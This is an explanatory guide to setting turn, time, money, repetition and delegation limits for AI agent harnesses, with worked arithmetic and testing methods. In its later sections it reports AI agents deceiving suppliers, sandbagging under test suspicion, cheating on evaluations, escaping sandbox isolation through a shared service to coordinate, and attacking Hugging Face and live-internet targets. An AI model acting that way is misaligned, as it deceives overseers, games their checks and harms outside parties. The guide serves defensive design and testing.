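OpenAI's o3-mini got stuck writing that it was about to move on to the next day without ever sending a proper tool call. It carried on like this for about 1,300 messages. A rule to end the run after 20 messages without a working tool call would have stopped it almost at once.

Running out of memory doesn't seem to explain the failures. Sonnet's sales stopped, on average, 51 days after its prompt reached its maximum length, while Haiku's stopped 24 days before its prompt did. Across nine models, Backlund and Petersson found a correlation of only 0.167 between the date sales stopped and the date the prompt filled up. Nine models are too few to rule out a moderate link, but the misread delivery dates are a more convincing explanation.

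Those models are now old, and their successors do far better on a harder version of the test. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds, and scores an agent on its bank balance after a simulated year. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (24 September 2026), GPT-6 Sol finished with an average of $14,428, Grok 4.7 with $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235. GPT-6 Astra leads the table with $15,515. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times as much.

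An average balance doesn't show how many runs derailed, though the spread of the results gives some indication. *AutoVend* (2026), a related benchmark, notes more generally that final results reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lists Astra's result at $15,515 ± $1,074. If a single run had ended near the original $500, the margin would have been more than $3,000, whether that is a standard deviation or a standard error. Astra therefore probably had no collapse like Sonnet's in those runs.

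A stronger model can still stick with a bad theory for a long time. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on a post by Andon Labs, describes a run in which Claude Fable 5.2 suspected throughout the simulated year that it was taking a test. When a supplier went bankrupt, it assumed this was a trap. It placed only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale prices, and it came twelfth. The agent was right that it was in a test, and the test does include suppliers that cheat. It is unclear how much its suspicion lowered its score, but a limit on turns or repeated actions would not have caught the problem.

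Finishing the year also doesn't mean an agent behaved well. Andon Labs reports that all three models in its September test deceived their suppliers and that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for.

### Choosing the limits

No single limit catches all of these failures without also stopping some useful runs, so designers usually need several:

| Limit | What it catches | What it misses or wrongly stops | How to set it from logged runs |
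|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | Any loop that keeps returning to the model, including endless replanning | Misses a command that never returns; stops long repairs that are going well | Slightly above the length of nearly all successful runs |
| Time | Commands that hang and very slow tools | Stops runs that are waiting for a download or for a person's approval | From the duration of successful runs, leaving out time spent waiting for people |
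| Money | Long prompts, expensive tools and hidden retries | Misses cheap loops that do damage; stops difficult jobs | From the full cost of successful runs, including every retry |
| Repeated actions | The same command with the same result | Misses commands with trivial changes; stops an agent that is checking whether a job has finished | Above the longest series of repeats in successful runs |
| Lack of progress | Varied but useless repairs, such as those based on a wrong diagnosis | Stops a slow diagnosis just before it succeeds | Above the longest gap between improvements in successful runs |

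Suppose the company has records of 1,000 repairs, of which 900 succeeded. By turn 60, 891 of the successful runs had finished, and the other nine finished by turn 100. The 100 failures kept going until something stopped them. If the company raises the limit from 60 turns to 100, it completes nine more repairs but lets 100 failing runs continue for another 40 turns each.

With the earlier figures for token growth, turns 61 to 100 use 3.26 million input tokens, which cost $6.52 per run. For 109 runs, the total is at most $711, or $79 for each extra repair. This may well be worth it if the alternative is an hour of an engineer's time, but it wouldn't be if each extra turn might restart a database that other servers depend on.

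The records can be misleading, though, if the agent already had a limit of 60 turns when the company collected them. They will contain no successful run longer than that, so 60 turns will look like enough. The company can get better data by letting some runs continue past the limit in a test environment. It should also set separate limits for different jobs, because 60 turns is generous for clearing a disk but may be too few for tracing an intermittent network fault.

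Repeating a command doesn't prove that an agent is stuck. An ordinary program that returns to exactly the same state and receives no new input will loop forever, but a language model agent's prompt usually grows at every turn, and the model's choices are partly random. The harness should therefore compare the result as well as the command. An agent that checks a download and gets 40%, then 55%, then 70% is waiting for it to finish. The harness should also look for short cycles, such as changing a setting, restarting, changing the setting back and restarting again.

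Progress is the most useful thing to measure, but also the hardest. The measure has to come from outside the agent, because a confused agent may report progress when there is none. For the server agent, it could be free disk space or the share of test orders that succeed. Many faults show no measurable progress until somebody fixes them. A strict rule that stopped the agent whenever progress stalled would also have ended Claude's work on the 167-year-old mathematical problem long before its 650th failed idea. It therefore makes sense to respond to a lack of progress with a fresh start or a message to an engineer, and to let the limits on turns, time and money end the run.

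The agent could also learn to satisfy a progress measure without doing anything useful, for example by deleting one small file every few turns. This is specification gaming again, but the fixed limits still end the run.

### Stopping halfway through a repair

A limit can stop an agent at a bad moment. Suppose the server agent has moved customers to another server, stopped the web service and changed half of a configuration file when it runs out of turns. Stopping there could leave the company worse off than if the agent had never started.

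Agent frameworks don't necessarily ensure that an agent stops. According to Hou and colleagues, the OpenAI Agents SDK, for instance, raises an error when an agent exceeds its maximum number of turns. The developer has to write code to handle that error. If the code restarts the agent, as it might after any other failure, the agent can keep running despite the limit.

A safer harness reserves some turns for cleanup. If the limit is 60 turns and cleanup takes at most five, the harness can block new repairs after turn 55 and allow only the tools needed to leave the server in a safe state. Ordinary code should do as much of the cleanup as possible, because a model that has spent 55 turns on the wrong diagnosis shouldn't be relied on to undo its own changes.

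The harness can deal with unfinished changes in three ways:

- It can undo them, for example by restoring a copy of the configuration file from before the run. Databases do this routinely with transactions, which either complete every change in a group or make none of them.
- It can finish them, if the remaining steps are few and well understood. This may be safer than undoing an update that is nearly complete.
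- It can hold everything where it is and call an engineer. Customers stay on the other server, and nobody touches the faulty one until she arrives.

Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone, although the harness can sometimes reduce the harm, for instance by sending a correction. Designers can plan for this by recording how to reverse each step before the agent takes it and leaving irreversible steps until all the others have succeeded.

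Holding also has risks. The faulty server now has no customers, so after ten minutes the old cost-saving program will switch it off. The designer has to consider what other systems will do while the server waits.

Stopping the model doesn't stop everything it started. A script may still be running in the background, and a scheduled task may start the next morning. The harness has to keep a list of these so that it can stop them too. It should also count the attempts to fix each fault across runs, using a counter that only an engineer can reset. Otherwise, if the health check is still failing, the monitoring system will start a new agent, with a new allowance of 60 turns, to fix the same fault.

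The engineer then needs to know which limit the run hit, what the agent changed and what the harness undid. The harness should take these facts from its own log rather than from the agent's report. If she lets the agent continue, the agent should check the server again before it acts, because its old plan describes the server as it was when the run stopped.

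## Agents that delegate to or interact with other agents

An agent that can start other agents may get around its own limits, because each new agent usually comes with a fresh allowance of turns, time and money. Delegation is useful when a job has separate parts, such as reading the logs of twelve servers at once, but the whole job can become very large while every agent stays within its limits.

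### How delegation multiplies a limit

Suppose the server agent can create four helpers, each helper can create four more, and this continues to a depth of five. The total number of agents is:

1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365

If each agent can take up to 60 turns, the whole tree can take up to 81,900. With the earlier figures for token growth, 60 turns cost $3.78, so the tree could cost about $5,160. A time limit would help less than usual because the 1,024 agents at the bottom can all run at once.

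Delegation is a recursive decision loop because every helper, like the agent that created it, must choose whether to do the task or split it up. Recursion in ordinary programs ends because each call gets a smaller problem, and the smallest one can be solved directly. When a language model splits "find out why the site is slow" into four investigations, they aren't necessarily smaller than the original task. A helper may even pass on the original question in different words.

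A limit on depth makes the tree of agents finite, but it can still be very large. With ten helpers per agent, a depth of five allows 111,111 agents. With four helpers per agent and a depth of two, there are at most 21.

A single limit for the whole job works here too, if the agents have to divide it among themselves. The turns an agent uses and the turns it gives its helpers must add up to no more than it received. If every agent has to follow this rule, the tree can never use more than the first agent's budget, whatever its shape. Suppose the job gets 300 turns, and each agent keeps a fifth of its share and divides the rest equally among four helpers:

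| Level | Agents | Turns each receives | Turns each keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 1 | 300 | 60 |
| Helpers | 4 | 60 | 12 |
| Helpers' helpers | 16 | 12 | 2 or 3 |

Agents at the next level would get two or three turns each, too few to do anything useful. The harness can therefore block the creation of any agent that would get fewer than, say, ten turns, so the tree stops growing after two levels.

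Dividing a budget of turns among helpers can waste some of them, because one helper may finish with 50 turns left while another runs out just before it finds the fault. Helpers should return the turns they don't use. All the agents can instead draw on a common pool, but then a helper stuck in a loop can use up the whole pool. A pool with a cap on each helper avoids most of both problems. If the harness subtracts turns only after each call, ten agents can each see that one turn is left and make a call, exceeding the budget by nine turns.

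Overspending happens in practice. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 incidents with deployed agents, including runaway loops, exhausted budgets and unlimited retries, but doesn't give the number that involved delegation.

### Who may delegate, and for how long

A budget limits how much work agents can do but not which actions they can take, so a helper with ten turns can still delete a database. In joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents not start unapproved delegation "without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". An expiry timer ends the helper's authority at a set time, and a grant chain records which agent or person gave which authority to whom.

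For example, the server agent might allow a helper to restart web server B until 3 a.m. The helper cannot extend the deadline, add another server or pass the permission on. If an engineer finds an odd restart at 2:40, she can trace it from the helper to the server agent to the original instruction. Without a traceable chain, she may not know that the helper existed. The agencies warn that operators can't always see sub-agents or long chains of delegation.

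The agencies also suggest separate roles, which they call orchestrator, reader and actuator. The server company might let only the orchestrator create other agents. Readers could look at logs but change nothing, and an actuator could carry out approved changes but not delegate. The tree would then have only one level below the orchestrator.

Each agent also needs its own identity, and other systems should refuse unregistered agents. This is partly to prevent the "confused deputy" problem, in which a privileged agent does something for someone who lacks permission to do it. An agent with no access to customer records could otherwise ask a database agent to fetch them. One protection is to check the permissions of both the original requester and the agent that carries out the request.

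For moderately risky actions, the agencies recommend approval by several agents, with a person added when the stakes are high. Extra approvals help only if the agents make different mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 10% of bad plans independently, 1% of bad plans get past both. If the reviewers run on the same model and have the same blind spots, as many as 10% could get past both.

Discussion can make reviewers less independent. In one case in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents criticised each other's forecasts, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. Reviewers should therefore give their verdicts before they see anyone else's.

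### Handing on a task that nobody has defined

The agencies' scenario for structural risks shows how delegation can go wrong with only three agents. One plans, another retrieves information and a third carries out actions. They choose their own tools and pass tasks to each other with little checking.

Suppose the server company uses this design. The planner asks the retrieval agent whether the database is "healthy", but nobody has defined the word. The retrieval agent sends some figures and asks which ones matter. The planner rewrites its plan and asks the action agent to "stabilise" the database. The action agent replies that it needs a diagnosis first, so the planner goes back to the retrieval agent with a slightly different question. Each reply is reasonable but starts another round. In the agencies' scenario, tool calls and messages increase until the system runs short of resources.

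Some operations then start failing, and agents fill the gaps with invented results that other agents accept as true. Next, an agent picks a malicious or badly configured outside tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the system. These instructions take over a second agent, which uses the others' trust to spread false information and reach sensitive data, so a vague request has led to an outage and then a security breach.

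The company can interrupt this sequence at several points. A shared budget would end the repeated questions. The harness could mark a failed tool call as failed, so no agent has to guess what it would have returned. An allow list could exclude the bad tool.

It is easiest to intervene at the first handoff. Every handoff should state the question, the form of the answer and when the task is complete. "Report the database's average response time over the last ten minutes, or return 'unavailable'" leaves the retrieval agent little to ask about. An agent that can't do a task should return it with a reason instead of passing it to another agent. Each task should also carry a count of its handoffs, so that the harness can send the task to an engineer after, say, three handoffs with no new information.

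### Two sensible rules and a $23 million book

Programs can also form a loop without delegating anything or belonging to the same company. In April 2011, the price of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on fruit flies, reached $23,698,655.93 on Amazon. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen explains how he found the cause by watching two sellers' prices for about a week. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) reported the same pattern.

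Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Several hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Profnath presumably wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen suspects that bordeebook didn't have the book and would have bought profnath's copy to fill any order, so it needed a higher price to make a profit.

Either rule would have worked well against a seller with a fixed price. Together, they multiplied both prices every day by:

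0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

The prices therefore rose by 26.8% a day, doubling about every three days. On 19 April, profnath cut its price to $106.23 and bordeebook's fell to $134.97. From there, the same two rules would have returned bordeebook's price to $23.7 million in 51 days.

Neither program had a check for absurd prices. A ceiling in either one would have been enough, because each price depended on the other. Moving more slowly would not have been enough. Here is what would happen to bordeebook's price if it started at $134.97 and only bordeebook changed its rule:

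| Bordeebook's rule | Price after 30 days |
|---|---|
| Original rule | About $169,000 |
| Move only halfway to the new price each day | About $5,900 |
| Original rule with a $200 ceiling | $200 |
| Average the original rule's price with a fixed $100 | About $137 |

Moving halfway still multiplies the price by 1.134 every day, so it only delays the problem. Averaging the price with a fixed $100 works because it reduces the daily multiplier to 0.634 and ties the price to something outside the loop. Even if the price started at $2 million, the gap between it and its resting point of $137 would shrink by 37% each day.

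The same arithmetic applies when agents create work for each other. Suppose a monitoring agent requests a repair after every alarm, and the server agent's repairs sometimes set off more alarms. If each repair leads to 0.8 further repairs on average, one fault leads to 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 repairs in total. If each leads to 1.2, the expected total grows without limit. Language models don't follow fixed multipliers as the booksellers' programs did, but a designer can estimate the average from logs and cap the number of repairs in case the average rises.

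### Why teams of agents fail

Agents designed to work as a team still often fail. Cemri and colleagues studied why in 2025 and identified 14 kinds of failure, which they called MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. According to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), experts developed the list by analysing records of runs, and a language model then labelled further runs.

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* gives the shares of three broad categories, based on more than 200 runs of systems built with seven frameworks:

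- System design accounted for 41.77% of the failures. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes these as agents departing from their task or role, and systems with no condition for stopping.
- Poor coordination accounted for 36.94%. For example, an agent ignored what another had told it, wandered off the task or restarted the conversation. The taxonomy calls this "inter-agent misalignment", which is different from a misaligned objective.
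- Poor checking of intermediate or final results accounted for 21.30%.

The collection later grew to 1,642 runs, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). That paper links the categories to three places where people can check a system: the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the test for whether the joint result is complete.

The percentages look more precise than they are, because it is often hard to say why a run failed. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that faulty runs often finished without any error message, and that language models asked to explain the same failures could disagree about the cause. If one agent misreads a vague instruction, a second fails to question the result and a third approves it, the run could reasonably belong in any of the three categories.

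A count of failures also doesn't show which behaviour causes them. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same list to both successful and failed runs. With Gemini 3 Flash, agents repeated steps in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. A limit on repetition alone could therefore stop more runs that would have succeeded than runs that would have failed.

Cemri and colleagues, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), concluded that "improvements in the base model capabilities will be insufficient" to prevent all these failures. They argued that a badly structured organisation can fail even when its members are capable. Models have improved a great deal since then. A better model may well notice a vague instruction or question a suspicious result, but it still can't tell when a job is finished if nobody has defined what counts as finished.

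Some failures come from how a designer arranges the agents. In another case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability. The later agents didn't check whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence, and the team gave a confident answer anyway. A stronger final agent might have noticed, but requiring each agent to pass on its evidence along with its conclusion would also have helped.

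Teams face further problems when their members work for different people and keep information from each other. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists several ways delegation can fail in such teams. For example, the lead agent may never discover that another agent has the ability it needs, or it may hand out work and not use the results. The scope of a task may also change as agents pass it on. If the server agent has to deal with a hosting provider's agent, the server agent's designer can't see the other agent's instructions or history, so precise handoffs matter even more.

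### Five towns with different models

An agent's behaviour, as well as its results, can depend on the agents around it. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which agents live in a shared town for weeks. The researchers, who work for Emergence AI, a company that builds agent systems, ran five towns that differed only in the model behind the agents.

Each town had ten agents, with roles such as scientist, engineer and conflict mediator. The agents had more than 120 tools, could vote on proposals and had to earn energy to survive. The rules banned theft, violence, arson and deception, but the tools made some of these possible. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* gives these results for the 15-day study:

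| Model | Crimes | What happened to the town |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten agents survived |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All the agents died within seven days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | The town ended after about four days |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crime was still rising at the end |
| Mixture of models | 352 | Seven agents died, and crime levelled off |

The crime totals are misleading because the towns lasted for different lengths of time. Gemini's total is nearly four times Grok's, but both towns averaged about 46 crimes a day. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes but also failed to do what they needed to survive, so their low total isn't evidence that they behaved well.

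The most useful result for a designer is that the Claude agents committed crimes in the mixed town but not in the all-Claude town. Emergence AI suggests that they picked up bad norms from the other agents. They may also have been responding to threats and thefts that never occurred in the all-Claude town. Either way, testing the model only among copies of itself would not have revealed the behaviour. The company could distinguish between these explanations by putting Claude agents in a town where they see crimes but never suffer any.

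Emergence AI also suggests that mixing models may have limited the disorder. This is less convincing, because crime levelled off when seven of the ten agents died, leaving far fewer to commit it.

These figures come from one run. The company says it ran each town several times and saw the same broad patterns, although the numbers varied. It doesn't claim that the models caused the differences between towns. Emergence AI's chief executive, Satya Nitta, told Mishra in an interview for the business site Verdict that prompts, memory, tools and incentives matter too. He also argued that safeguards inside models can never be enough and promoted the company's own approach, which adds mathematical verification. The study didn't test that approach, so it doesn't show that verification would have kept the towns peaceful.

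### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working alone on cyber security tests formed a team. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The main accounts are METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR employees wrote with a researcher from Redwood Research, and a technical report by OpenAI.

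The tests came from a collection called ExploitGym. Each task gave an agent a program with a known security flaw. The agent had to use that flaw to obtain a hidden piece of data, called a flag, and was told that any other method would fail.

For some programs this was impossible, because the flaw gave no access to the flag. For instance, the agent that started the main message board was working on a program whose flaw affected only data that the program discarded. ExploitGym's creators didn't intend to include such programs, but it can be hard to tell whether a flaw is exploitable. They estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs have this problem. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

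#### What OpenAI had assumed

OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox and intended to keep the agents isolated from each other and the internet. But the agents needed to install software, so all the sandboxes were connected to one internal service that supplied it. Agents could see traces of what others had done on the service and leave traces of their own, so they could send each other messages.

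Warnings had appeared as early as May, when an agent in training that lacked a file left a note on the service asking others to upload it. More agents found such notes and began replying. They used a credential that OpenAI had given to all of them, so at that stage they didn't need to break into anything. On 27 June, responders to a security alert found that agents in a test were using the service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

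Heavy use by agents then took the service down on 4 July. OpenAI replaced it, removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the routes it knew the agents had used. It restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to leave messages on the replacement, which they could all still write to.

#### How the agents organised themselves

The main board started on the evening of 8 July with a request for help on an impossible task. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, the total had passed 70,000 messages and files.

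The agents soon began delegating. The board's founder met another agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget, and handed over its research. The second agent went on to coordinate hundreds of others. METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that received its assignments often passed parts of them on, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that began with this coordinator. The agents also developed signals for claiming a job, vetoing a step or telling others to stop, although these didn't always prevent conflicts.

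Each agent's budget therefore did little to limit the project, because when one agent ran low, another could continue its work. When an agent was nearly out of budget, others sometimes recruited it for experiments that might teach the group something but could ruin its own task.

Most of this work was an attempt to deceive the program that the agents thought would score them. They had worked out how to produce a correct flag for any task within hours. However, they had read the paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent days trying to get round that check. As far as METR knows, OpenAI hadn't included one, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags on the first night.

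#### Why they attacked Hugging Face

METR concludes that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, because they hoped that Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents' wish to steal solutions. METR's explanation fits better, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Both behaviours are forms of specification gaming.

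The attack grew very quickly on 11 July, once an agent found a way to read files on one of Hugging Face's servers. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. In their written reasoning, they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

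Training may have encouraged this. OpenAI teaches its models to cooperate through an official tool, and its later review found that some had also learned to improvise other ways to communicate when the tool was switched off. Serious cases of unauthorised communication became much more common over one of the training runs behind the main model. Some agents may also have treated requests on the board as instructions. If so, they had no reliable way to tell whether an instruction came from the people in charge or from another agent.

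OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board, which fits the idea that they looked for other routes once the legitimate ones had failed.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity in its own systems until 19 July. By the end of the period METR studied, the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer.

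#### How far to trust the accounts

METR's report is unusually detailed, but it isn't completely independent. OpenAI chose the dates investigated and could remove confidential material, though METR says it removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. The roughly 1,300 records were so long that AI agents did most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. The agents doing the reading made mistakes that the researchers didn't notice for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying.

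OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking someone without authorisation. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who have long doubted claims that AI will escape human control, take a more moderate view. According to The Indian Express, they admit that companies' basic controls were worse than they had expected. But they point out that the agents were still trying to complete assigned tasks, that people could intervene, and that there is little evidence the agents had lasting goals.

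Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that the incident doesn't show a lasting goal. Some agents risked their own tasks for the group, but many of them believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag, so they had little to lose. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is only partly reassuring, because the agents didn't need a lasting goal to organise an attack.

A product's normal design may reduce the risk considerably. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do. In a later test, it found that ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during these tasks more than a hundredfold. That is encouraging for companies that use the finished product. However, OpenAI ran the test itself, and a small chance per agent matters more when tens of thousands run at once.

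### Assumptions to write down and test

OpenAI's agents were separate in the sense that each had its own sandbox, task and budget. They were not separate in what they could read, whom they listened to or how they reacted to an impossible task. A designer should write down each kind of separation she relies on, along with a way to find out whether it holds:

| Assumption | How it can fail | A way to check |
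|---|---|---|
| Agents can't exchange information. | They can all write to a shared service. | List everything two agents can both reach, leave a harmless note there from one and see whether the other can read it. |
| The company can tell its agents apart. | They use the same credential. | Cancel one agent's credential and confirm that only that agent loses access. |
| Limits on each agent also limit the job. | An agent hands its work to another with more budget. | Add up the turns and money spent on each task across all agents. |
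| Agents take orders only from authorised people and agents. | They follow requests from strangers. | Plant a request from an unknown agent for something outside the task. |
| Agents make different mistakes. | They run on the same model. | Give several reviewers the same faulty plans and count how often they all approve one. |
| Other programs won't react to the agent. | A pricing rule or a cost-saving program responds to each change. | List the programs that respond to what the agent changes, and run them together in a simulation. |

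The first check should cover channels that nobody uses yet. OpenAI knew about the notes on its software service before it restarted the tests, but blocking the known routes didn't show that there were no others. If agents must share something, read-only access is safer. For example, a service that supplies software could give each sandbox its own copy and discard the copy when the run ends.

If the server company runs several agents, it will probably want them to share notes, so that one doesn't repeat a repair that another has tried. But a wrong diagnosis in those notes can mislead every agent, and an agent can mistake a request in them for an order. The harness could restrict the notes to commands and their results, like the list it gives a fresh run, and label each entry with the time and the agent's identity.

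The company may not need several agents that can make changes. One agent could handle each fault and start a few helpers that only read logs. The helpers would share its budget and could not delegate further. Repairs would take longer when several servers failed at once, but an engineer could still work out afterwards which agent had done what.

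## Testing the design and deciding whether it is ready

The server company now has a complete design. It still has to find out whether the parts work as expected and decide how much testing would justify letting the agent run on live servers.

### A testing procedure

A search of the code for loops without limits can come first, since it doesn't require running the agent. After that, the designer can work through six steps:

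1. Write down what the design takes for granted. The company assumes, for example, that the agent cannot turn off security updates, and that customers are on a healthy server whenever a run ends.
2. For each assumption, write a test that could prove it wrong. An engineer could log in with the agent's account and try to turn off the updates herself, then give the agent a fault that it could fix most easily by turning them off.
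3. Run each test many times, because the model's choices are partly random.
4. Vary the tools and the obstacles. A command may hang, a password may expire, or the dashboard may disagree with the logs.
5. Include tasks that the agent cannot finish within its rules, such as a repair that needs approval from a team that never answers. The right result is a safe stop and an honest explanation. *ImpossibleBench* exposed a lot of cheating with tasks of this kind.
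6. Repeat the tests after every change to the model, the prompt, the tools or the permissions.

Testing every combination of obstacles soon becomes impractical. Four variables with three settings each (the fault, the failing tool, the load on the servers and how quickly an engineer answers) give 81 combinations. But nine well-chosen combinations include every pair of settings, such as a full disk together with an engineer who never answers. Software testers have long used this method to find problems that appear only when two conditions occur together, though it can miss problems that require three.

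The last step is easy to skip when the new model is supposed to be better. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of an interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said that the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead without asking permission. A company that relied on its tests of the older model would have missed both changes.

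### Why one good run proves little

An agent that fails half its jobs has an even chance of passing a single test. Some benchmarks make such an agent look even more reliable by reporting pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. With a 50% success rate, pass@8 is 99.6%. This measure makes sense when somebody can throw away the bad attempts, as with candidate patches for a bug. It is less suitable for an agent working on a live server, where a bad attempt may do damage before anyone can discard it.

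In 2024, researchers at the software company Sierra proposed a stricter measure for *τ-bench*, their test of customer-service agents. The measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at a task. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass^k equals *pᵏ*, so an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, had a pass^8 below 25% on the test's retail tasks.

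To estimate pass^k from *n* recorded attempts, of which *c* succeeded, the tester works out what share of all possible groups of *k* attempts contain only successes:

C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. With eight successes in ten attempts, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 47%. The tester then averages these estimates over all tasks.

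Pass^k also helps show how failures are distributed across kinds of fault. Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of their repairs. One succeeds 90% of the time on every kind of fault, while the other always fixes nine kinds and never fixes the tenth. The first has a pass^8 of 43% and the second 90%. The second agent is much easier to use safely, because the company can send the tenth kind of fault straight to an engineer.

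### How many runs it takes to find a rare failure

If an agent fails with probability *p* on each run, the chance that it gets through *n* independent runs without failing is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If the true rate were higher than this, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

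| Runs without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate | Failures a day at 10,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 1 |

An agent that completes 300 test runs without a failure could still fail about 100 times a day if it handles 10,000 jobs a day. The runs are much weaker evidence about any particular situation. If the company spreads about 300 runs over its nine combinations of obstacles, each combination gets 34, and 34 clean runs in one combination are compatible with a failure rate of 8.4% there.

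A single failure raises the number of runs needed to support the claim that the failure rate is below 1% from about 300 to 473. The company could instead fix the fault and start a new set of 300, but it must not keep starting again until a set comes out clean, because selecting among test results leads to the same optimizer's curse as selecting among plans. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing any one set of 300 and about a 40% chance of passing at least one set in ten.

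Testing for very rare failures is too expensive. At the earlier price of $3.78 for a 60-turn run, 30,000 runs would cost about $113,000, and one failure per 10,000 jobs would still be intolerable if each failure destroyed the customer database. For failures that serious, the company is better off removing the permission that makes them possible and testing that the removal works.

### Ten runs out of 122

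In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found an uncommon but serious failure while comparing two simulated networks that it uses to test how well models can carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs (8.2%), an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations.

At that rate, a tester who does five runs has a 35% chance of seeing the behaviour, and she needs 36 runs for a 95% chance.

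Individual models differ widely from the average. Anthropic's Mythos 5 seems to account for nine of the ten runs, out of its 43, or about 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounts for the other one, out of 35 runs, or about 3%. If these were the true rates, a tester would need 13 runs for a 95% chance of seeing Mythos 5 take such an action at least once, and 104 runs for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no such action in their 44 runs, but even if they all shared one failure rate, it could be as high as 6.6%.

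None of these rates applies to ordinary use. AISI allowed open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do. The task was to break into a network, and the instructions didn't specifically tell the agents to leave the open internet alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. The prompt can't fully explain the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

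The runs weren't independent either. One agent left accounts and files on a public website, and later agents found and used them. Most of the actions AISI catalogued came from a single line of activity by one agent. The ten runs therefore provide less information than ten independent failures would, so the calculations above are only a rough guide.

AISI now checks that its tasks are solvable by the intended route. A designer should do the same, because an impossible task is a useful test only if she knows it is impossible.

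### How scoring changes the verdict

The result of a test can also depend on how the tester scores runs in which the agent broke the rules. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

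With METR's standard ReAct harness, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had evaluated. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate varied enormously with the treatment of such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
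| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

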